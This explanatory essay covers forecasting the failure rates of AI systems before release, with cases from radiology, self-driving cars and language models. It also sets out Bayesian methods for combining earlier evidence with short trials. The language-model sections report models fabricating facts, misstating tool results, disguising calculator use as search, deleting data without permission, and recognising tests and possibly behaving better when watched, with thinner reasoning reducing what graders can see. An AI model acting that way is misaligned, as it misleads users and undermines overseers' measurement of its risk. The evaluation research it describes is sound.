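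The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, severe events to other techniques. If F recorded whether the car crashed, it would probably be zero in all 138 real runs, so engineers could not calculate a correlation. Close agreement on following distance is some evidence that the simulator is realistic, but engineers would still have to argue that this evidence applies to crashes.

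### Simulate the hospital around the model

Simulation can also cover the people and queues around a model. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that simulated a whole care pathway, including how often patients arrive, how long each step takes, how many staff and beds are available, and how often clinicians follow the software's advice. Correctly predicting which patients will deteriorate won't save them if intensive care has no free beds, and an accuracy score doesn't measure bed availability. Of at least 886 studies of decision-support software over three decades, fewer than 3% used such a simulation. Those that did mostly measured patient outcomes, delays and costs, and neglected the effect on staff.

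The hospital group could use a simulation to estimate how much time an urgent scan loses when the model wrongly marks it as routine. Suppose nine scans an hour arrive at random in a busy period, and one radiologist takes six minutes to read each. If scans are read in order of arrival, the average wait is 27 minutes. A model with the clearance figures quoted earlier would mark 6.5% of scans as urgent. Those scans would wait about three minutes and the rest 29, so an urgent scan wrongly marked as routine would lose only two minutes. With the specificity measured in Denmark, the model would mark 27% of scans as urgent and the wrongly marked scan would wait 36 minutes, so false alarms make each miss more dangerous.

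Averages hide the worst nights, when arrivals surge and a radiologist is ill. The group's model misses about eight urgent findings a year, so a plain simulation would rarely produce one on such a night. The group could instead simulate only missed findings on overloaded nights and weight the results by how often each occurs. It can check the simulator by running the queue without the model and comparing the simulated waits with those logged in its silent trial.

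### Failures that the simulator cannot produce

If a simulator contains no fog, the estimated rate of crashes caused by fog is zero. In the formula, p(x) is zero for every foggy run, so changing q or adding runs cannot correct the estimate. Feng and colleagues list six layers of a driving scenario and say they mainly modelled two, the road's shape and the moving vehicles. Their crash rate therefore leaves out any crash that requires bad weather, a faded lane marking or a temporary roadworks sign. Similarly, if the Toronto team had simulated ultrasound images in the format of their training data, the simulation would not have revealed that the model would mark every kidney for surgery.

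Testers can add to the simulator each failure mechanism they learn about from incident reports, expert review or a parallel trial. They depend on live running for evidence about the ones they haven't thought of. Suppose the group uses simulation to estimate a failure rate of one in a million, give or take 10%, and finds no failure of a kind missing from the simulator in its three-month silent trial of 12,500 scans. By the failure-free bound, such failures could still occur in up to 240 scans in a million. The upper limit on the total failure rate is then about 241 in a million, and a hundred times as many simulated runs would hardly change it.

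## Forecast a language model's failures before release

A simulator leaves out whatever its builders didn't think of, and to simulate a chatbot's users they would have to think of everything people might type. A company that already runs a chatbot can avoid much of that work because it has records of real conversations with its current model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe *deployment simulation*, in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replays such conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave.

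### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developers draw a random sample of user messages from recent use of the old model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
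4. The developers add any new kinds to their list. For each kind, they fix the instructions of a *grader*, a language model that decides whether a reply shows that behaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If the developers could change the graders between steps 4 and 5, nobody could tell whether a different rate came from the model or from the grading.

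As in a parallel trial, the inputs are real and the new model's replies affect nobody. But the inputs are recorded conversations that the old model helped to shape. Each test covers only one reply, and nobody knows what the user would have typed next. (In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.) The method is predictive because it assumes that people will bring the same kinds of conversation to the new model. Replay would be simpler for the hospital group, which could run an updated version of its model on last year's scans, because no scan would depend on how the old version had marked the one before.

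### How the forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out conversations that had attached files or came from business customers or people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates. Eleven were kinds of unacceptable content, such as harassment. Most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The table shows the rates for six of the 20, in flagged replies per 100,000.

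| Behaviour | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstated tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as its predecessor, but its forecast rate of calculator hacking was 21 times too low. That forecast came from about three flagged replies in roughly 200,000. Chance can't explain the error, because three flagged replies are compatible with a simulated rate of at most about 4 per 100,000, and the actual rate was about 30 per 100,000.

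OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 over 60 pairs, one for each behaviour in each of three releases. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and anyone who knew which behaviours were common would have achieved a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 pairs, the correlation with actual rates works out at about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

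A developer mostly wants to know what will change in a new release. OpenAI's usual test consists of difficult prompts, which are past user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. The simulation was right in five cases where the prompts were wrong, and never the reverse. By the coin-toss calculation used earlier for the model and the radiologists, a 5-to-0 split gives p = 0.0625, which is suggestive but not conclusive. For nine of the 13 cases, which came from earlier releases, the researchers made the forecasts in retrospect.

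The simulation did not do better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts, then averaged the scores over the 20 behaviours. The simulation scored better on 11 of them but had a slightly worse average (p = 0.66). It was closer to the real rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. A few common behaviours largely determine the average. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation, though researchers should not choose which behaviours to count after seeing the results.

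The forecasts in the table also came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates, so the results couldn't influence them. An approver in March would have had only the first set, which beat estimates from the difficult prompts for seven of nine behaviours (p = 0.13). The April set beat them for eight (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error in the estimates from the prompts, which reduced the count to six of nine (p = 0.047). They don't treat this corrected result as confirmation.

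The audit in step 3 has less evidence behind it. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to them. Their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They take this as evidence that none occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

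### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the test environment differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Then

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / actual rate)

The first factor measures the effect of starting from the old model's conversations. The second measures the mismatch between the test environment and the live product. The two errors can partly cancel, so a forecast may be close to the true rate even when both are present.

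The second factor contributed most to the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The mismatch must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed from the live service's, and they have since fixed this.

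The forecast also depends on which old conversations are used. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between models. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of the weekly variation.

### Tools that change the world

A coding assistant is harder to test this way. In a single task it may search files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times, and each result depends on the current state of those systems. Developers can rarely recreate all of those conditions. If they let an unreleased model act on live systems instead, it could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

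OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

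A convincing simulation could still produce the wrong failure rates. OpenAI tested this more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and the simulated rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

OpenAI has also published forecasts on the day of a release, before anyone could adjust them to fit the outcome. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break the company's harassment policy. The estimate excludes the effect of filters and other safeguards, so users should see fewer such replies. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that the method's estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

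### Replay public conversations

Outside evaluators without access to OpenAI's private records can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with newer models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the replay correctly predicted which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

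Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine where forecasts from WildChat fail. Over a slightly different set of models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviours most closely tied to using tools or carrying out long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Few WildChat conversations resemble such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

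Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with its rivals' private data. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial test conversations, the two methods agreed on 53 of 55 pairwise comparisons. This agreement may only show that both methods measure general quality. The judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's other models.

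### Forecast the worst query from a small test

Replay counts failures, so it can't distinguish a model that would never fail from one that hasn't failed yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how close each query comes to causing a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a forbidden answer once. They call the chance of the unwanted answer the query's *elicitation probability*, p, and turn it into a score:

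score = −ln(−ln p)

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, take the ten highest scores in a test set and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries with at least this score) = a · score + b

Jones and colleagues then extend the line to rarer queries. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they read off the score that one query in 100,000 should reach. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It holds for many distributions, but they have to assume it holds for theirs.

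Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. Then about one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and about one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third (from 6 to 4).

| Queries | Exponent | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
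|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

This example uses only two points, but a real forecast uses all ten. Even with ten, one unusual query in the test set can tilt the line and change the forecast greatly.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

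For an approver, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

The worst query isn't the only concern, because many small chances add up. If a service answers *n* queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a failure, this comes to 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

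To get these probabilities with little compute, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the chance of one fixed wording of the unwanted answer, but a model can give the same information in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of any harmful reply to a given query. It uses importance sampling, drawing replies from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful replies more often. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

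Testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When the researchers took only the most likely reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testers can't treat one wording as typical of the rest.

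Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the risk from the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But the 7,725 consisted of 25 versions of each of 309 requests, and they divided these at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts. This tests whether the method can handle new wordings, but gives little evidence about new subjects. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters and a reliable judge of harm. The researchers tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason in writing before they answer.

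### Once in ten million conversations

Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at all in a replay of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

So the developers would have a better than 90% chance of seeing no such failures, yet a service with a billion conversations would have about 100 of them. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developers would have to replay 30 million conversations. If auditors need ten examples to notice a pattern, the developers would have to replay around 200 million conversations to be nearly certain of getting them.

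OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one example on average. If the replay contained none, the failure-free bound would rule out only rates above 3 in 200,000.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong and reweight the results. This would help only if the old conversations include the circumstances that cause the failure. Extrapolating from the highest scores has the same weakness, because the fitted line describes only queries like those in the test.

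### New uses and adaptive users

A more capable model attracts new uses. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 replies per 100,000 in the old kinds of conversation, and the replay measures this exactly. After release, 2% of replies involve a new tool, and the rate for those is 1,000 per 100,000. The overall rate is then 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 30 per 100,000, three times the forecast. Replaying more old conversations would not have revealed this, because none of them contain the tool. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

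Someone who is refused a forbidden answer may also rephrase the request and try again, but a replay stops after one reply. Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that users would not change their queries in response to the model. If users learn which queries work, dangerous queries will become more common than in the test, and a forecast made from ordinary past use will be too low, especially for deliberate misuse.

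### Graders that rely on visible reasoning

The check in step 5 uses the same graders as the forecast, so it shows only whether the forecast predicted what those graders would flag. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50,000, it adds 2 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the recorded rate. The two can match perfectly even though, for extremist content, those false alarms would make up nearly half of GPT-5.4's recorded rate.

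For dishonesty, the graders also read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. For example, they count a reply as a fabricated fact if the reasoning indicates that the model is presenting something untrue as true. Suppose two models each do this in 100 replies per 100,000, but the second writes down less of its reasoning. If the graders catch 80% of the first model's cases and 40% of the second's, the recorded rate halves although the behaviour hasn't changed. The check after release would show the same false improvement.

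Hiding the reasoning from the graders gives some idea of how much they depend on it. In the WildChat replay, the average error for these behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. For concealed uncertainty, however, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled.

This problem is already arising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, tends to produce shorter and less informative reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning is more often nearly empty.

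### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, which would make its measured failure rate too low. Artificial tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of another copy's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each type of traditional test, 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations.

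They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of tests designed to reveal scheming. Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, but replayed conversations came close to real ones on both measures.

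The results for GPT-6 Astra were less reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Because both models were given the same tasks and simulated tools, any flaw that affected them equally would not invalidate the comparison.

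But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% across several models in the original work. A judge comparing Astra's simulated runs with real ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

The awareness that appears in Astra's reasoning probably can't explain its lower count. If Astra had behaved perfectly in those 9.6% of runs and normally in the rest, the replay would understate its failure rate by only about a tenth, provided those tasks were no riskier than the others. When OpenAI compared the models on only the tasks where neither showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

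Neither calculation covers a model that recognises a test without writing that it has. This is a greater concern when the model writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in six artificial settings. In its reasoning, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these mentions, and because it had only a few days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

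## Combine earlier evidence with a short trial

The forecasts described so far depend on assumptions that live running could test, but a trial of practical length proves little by itself. Approvers usually have some forecasts and some trial results, and Bayesian inference can combine them. Before the trial, the assessor judges from the earlier evidence how probable each possible failure rate is. These probabilities are called the *prior*. After the trial, the assessor raises the probability of the rates that made the trial's result likely and lowers the others.

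Suppose the hospital group also wants the software to return a usable result for nearly every scan, failing on fewer than 1 in 1,000. By the failure-free bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 scans without a failure, or 22 days. The supplier already has evidence from development and from other hospitals, and the group would like to use it to shorten the trial.

### Why an "uninformative" prior can mislead

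An assessor with no firm opinion might choose a prior that statisticians call uninformative. The uniform prior makes every failure rate equally probable, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. After 1,000 scans without a failure, the chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 63% under the uniform prior and 84% under the Jeffreys prior, a difference that comes entirely from the choice of prior.

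The choice of prior matters less when there are more failures. In Zhao and colleagues' examples of fatal car crashes, the uniform prior requires 1% more driving than the Jeffreys prior after 43 deaths and 21% more after one. With no deaths, it would require 56% more.

Neither prior is neutral. The uniform prior implies an even chance that the software fails on more than half of all scans. A few clean scans rule that out, so the assessor's confidence rises quickly. A sceptic would worry more about software that fails slightly more often than the target allows, because it could easily pass a short trial.

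### The least favourable prior

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence justifies, rather than a complete prior. The assessor then uses the prior that gives the claim the least support among all those that fit the statement.

Suppose the assessor can justify confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, which is stricter than the target *p*. If the true failure probability is *x*, the chance of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − x)^n. After a trial without failures, the weight of each possible value of *x* is its prior probability times that chance. Confidence that the system meets the target is the weight of the values up to *p* divided by the total weight.

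To make this as small as possible, a sceptic would put all of θ at ε, where a clean trial is least likely among the good values. The sceptic would put the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*. Anything lower would count in the claim's favour, and anything higher would be less likely to survive the trial. This gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

If the group is 80% confident that the software fails on at most 1 scan in 10,000, then θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001. After 1,000 clean scans,

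confidence = 0.8 × 0.905 / (0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.368) = 91%

Confidence reaches 95% after about 1,730 clean scans, or 13 days instead of 22. (Unlike the failure-free bound's 95%, this is a probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's beliefs.)

The saving depends heavily on θ.

| Confidence before the trial (θ) | Clean scans needed for 95% | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 24 |
| 60% | 2,820 | 21 |
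| 80% | 1,730 | 13 |
| 90% | 830 | 6 |

Below about 56%, the conservative method requires more scans than the failure-free bound. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they revisited the estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show that they match human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

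This prior can't support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, however long the trial runs, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is that low.

Few assessors would believe that only two failure rates are possible, as the worst prior assumes. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that this prior is the most critical reading of the evidence that the assessor's beliefs allow, not a description of those beliefs. It also changes with the question. If the group asks instead for the chance that the next 1,000 scans will all be clean, the paper's method gives at least 85% after the first 1,000. For the next 10,000, it gives at least 31%. Without the earlier evidence, the rule for clean runs described above gives only 50% and 9%. Reusing the two-point prior from the original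 claim would have given 33% for the next 10,000 scans, which is slightly too optimistic.

Even with good earlier evidence, it would take years to see enough cases of the rare finding. Suppose the group is 80% confident that the model misses at most 2% of these findings, and wants 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10%. It would need 19 cases without a miss, which would take almost four years to collect, compared with almost six without the earlier evidence. A three-month trial with one such case, correctly marked, would raise confidence only from 80% to 81%. Any strong claim about the rare finding after such a trial would rest almost entirely on the earlier evidence.

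### A replacement thought to be better

When a new version replaces an old one, the old version's record is often the best evidence available. Regulators accept informal arguments of this kind. The FDA clears many medical devices as "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how strong a claim such an argument can support.

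In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 11%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that it always fails. Ten demands without a failure reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. Further testing can never bring it below 0.1%, because the new system may be only as good as the old one, which may only just meet its bound.

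If the assessor could also justify 50% confidence that the old system had no faults at all, 10,000 clean demands would lower the figure to 0.0037%. That confidence might be reasonable for simple protection software, but it is hard to defend for a model that reads images. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that some error is unavoidable if people disagree about the right label for an image. For a learned system, the assessor would instead need evidence that the old version's failure rate was much lower than 0.1%.

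Littlewood and colleagues show that using what is known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is 1 in 1,000. After the new system handles 10,000 demands without a failure, this prior gives a failure probability of about 1 in 12,000, while the worst case is about 1 in 7,200. The worst case is higher because "no worse" allows the new system to have improved just enough to survive the trial if the old one was bad, and not at all if the old one was good.

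The assessor also has to justify the confidence that the new system is no worse. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several grounds for it, such as fixing known faults, adding an independent safety monitor or using a better development process. It proposes limiting the confidence according to how often similar changes have made things worse. This confidence is hard to justify for a retrained model, because training on new examples can change its answer to any scan. In their study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues add that a record of steady improvement doesn't show that the latest update, which is the one people will use, is an improvement.

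### A changed setting

The same reasoning applies when the setting changes but the system does not. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the record. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because experience in a similar setting is still relevant.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and will spend the summer in the same city. Adverse conditions account for 14% of winter driving scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. For each season, the assessor also has the same beliefs as in the hospital example, with θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001. They calculate that 1,000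 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones.

A formula from Salako and colleagues helps to explain why the winter evidence is worth so little. If φ is the confidence that summer is no worse, the worst prior includes three possibilities that a clean winter leaves open:

- The car is good in both seasons, failing at rate ε. This has a prior probability of φ + θ − 1, or 0.7.
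- The car is slightly too unreliable in both seasons, failing at rate *p*. This has a probability of φ − θ, or 0.1.
- The car is perfect in winter and slightly too unreliable in summer. This has a probability of 1 − φ, also 0.1.

The remaining 0.1 goes to a car that always fails in winter, which one clean scenario rules out. After *n* clean winter scenarios and no summer driving,

confidence in summer = 0.7(1 − ε)^n / [0.7(1 − ε)^n + 0.1(1 − p)^n + 0.1]

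| Clean winter scenarios | Weight: good in both | Weight: too unreliable in both | Weight: too unreliable only in summer | Confidence in summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.633 | 0.037 | 0.100 | 82% |
| 2,200 | 0.562 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.258 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 72% |

Winter driving without failures gradually rules out the possibility that the car is unreliable in both seasons, but not that it is unreliable only in summer, so the gain in confidence levels off. Eventually confidence falls, because even a good car would probably have failed at least once in so many scenarios, and a perfect winter record starts to suggest that the car is perfect only in winter. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

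By this formula, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones, which is close to the published figure of 120. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also report 89.9% confidence after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, which seems too high because a prior that meets all their stated conditions gives only 84.7%.

It seems absurd that a perfect winter should count against the car in summer, and Salako and colleagues agree that readers will rightly object. They advise the assessor to look for evidence that rules this belief out and to state that evidence formally. If nobody can find any, the doubt about the car's summer performance may be justified.

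The assessor also needs direct evidence about the new setting. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has met its target in one city after 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no worse, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, far more than in the first city, because the assessor began with strong evidence about the car's safety in the first city but has only a comparison for the second.

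The hospital group couldn't argue this way about the smaller hospitals it plans to take over, because it expects their older scanners to make the model perform worse. It could instead use a deliberately difficult test. If blurred scans and unfamiliar scanners are more common in the test than in those hospitals, and the failure rate for each kind of scan stays the same, the model should do no worse in service than in the test.

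### Where θ comes from

A fair objection is that the calculation is rigorous but its main input is a guess. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development measurements, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Zhao and colleagues would base θ on what share of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as good as intended. If eight of the supplier's last ten products failed on at most 1 scan in 10,000, that would suggest θ = 0.8. But eight out of ten is compatible with a long-run share anywhere from 44% to 97%, and if θ were 0.5, using the prior would lengthen the trial. The history is also slow to collect. Showing with 95% confidence that a single product met the 1-in-10,000 level takes about 30,000 scans without a failure, which would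 take a group of this size seven months.

Zhao and colleagues expect much of the early confidence in self-driving cars to come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, which engineers can check by established methods. The hospital group could similarly use a short conventional program to send any scan without a result to the front of the queue. No such program can recognise a bleed that the model has missed, so high values of θ are hardest to justify for missed bleeds, the failures that matter most.

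In their 2026 paper on monitors for self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interviews with experts, which nuclear risk analysts have used when data were scarce. They present the interviews as a way to make judgements open to inspection, not to find a correct value of θ. If experts can defend several values, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each. The group would need 2,820 clean scans at 60% confidence but only 830 at 90%, so it should plan for 2,820 unless it can settle the disagreement.

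### Count each piece of evidence once

The formula assumes θ doesn't already reflect the trial's results. Suppose an assessor starts with 62% confidence, sees 1,000 clean scans and correctly raises it to 80%. If the assessor then enters 80% as θ and counts the same 1,000 scans again, the formula gives 91%. This could easily happen if the supplier's reliability report included the first week of the group's trial.

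Zhao, Banks and colleagues use development evidence to set the initial confidence and then, in a separate step, operational data to raise it. The group can keep these steps separate by recording θ, and the evidence for it, before the trial starts. It needs the same care when the setting changes. If the assessor is 80% confident about summer only because of the winter record, the group shouldn't count that record again as winter evidence.

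Treating dependent demands as independent causes a similar error, because several clean scans may provide little more evidence than one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses this by including doubt about independence in the calculation. In an example from Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, confidence calculated with such doubt rises at first and then falls towards zero as the clean run grows, because a long clean run might only mean that conditions stayed easy.

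### What one failure does

The simplest version of the method stops working after a single failure. The assessor said only that the failure probability was probably at most ε, which allows for it being exactly zero whenever it is within that bound. A failure rules out zero, so the worst-case confidence in the bound drops to zero, and no amount of later failure-free operation can restore it.

To avoid this, the assessor has to justify a lower limit on the failure probability of even the best system. In the hospital example, if the system fails on exactly one scan, the number of scans needed for 95% confidence depends on that limit.

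| Lowest failure probability considered possible | Scans needed, including one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,220 |
| 1 in a million | 8,470 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 29,200 |
| Zero | No number is enough |

An ordinary count that allows one failure needs about 4,740 scans, which is fewer than the conservative method now needs. If the failure came on the scan after confidence reached 95%, confidence would fall to 18% even with the most lenient limit in the table.

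A failure is also evidence against the argument that produced θ. The supplier might attribute the failure to bad luck, and the group could then agree to extend the trial. If the supplier repairs the software instead, the group has to assess a new version. Salako and colleagues warn that the new assessment may be too optimistic if it leaves out what the fault revealed about the earlier assumptions.

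The log also has to record what kind of failure occurred. Suppose the software can fail by returning no result or by attaching one patient's result to another patient's scan, and the assessor has justified a lower limit of 1 in 100,000 for all failures together. If the log records only "one failure", 6,220 scans are enough. But the assessor hasn't ruled out that good versions sometimes return nothing but never mix up patients. If that is so and the failure was a mix-up, this isn't a good version, and confidence would fall to zero.

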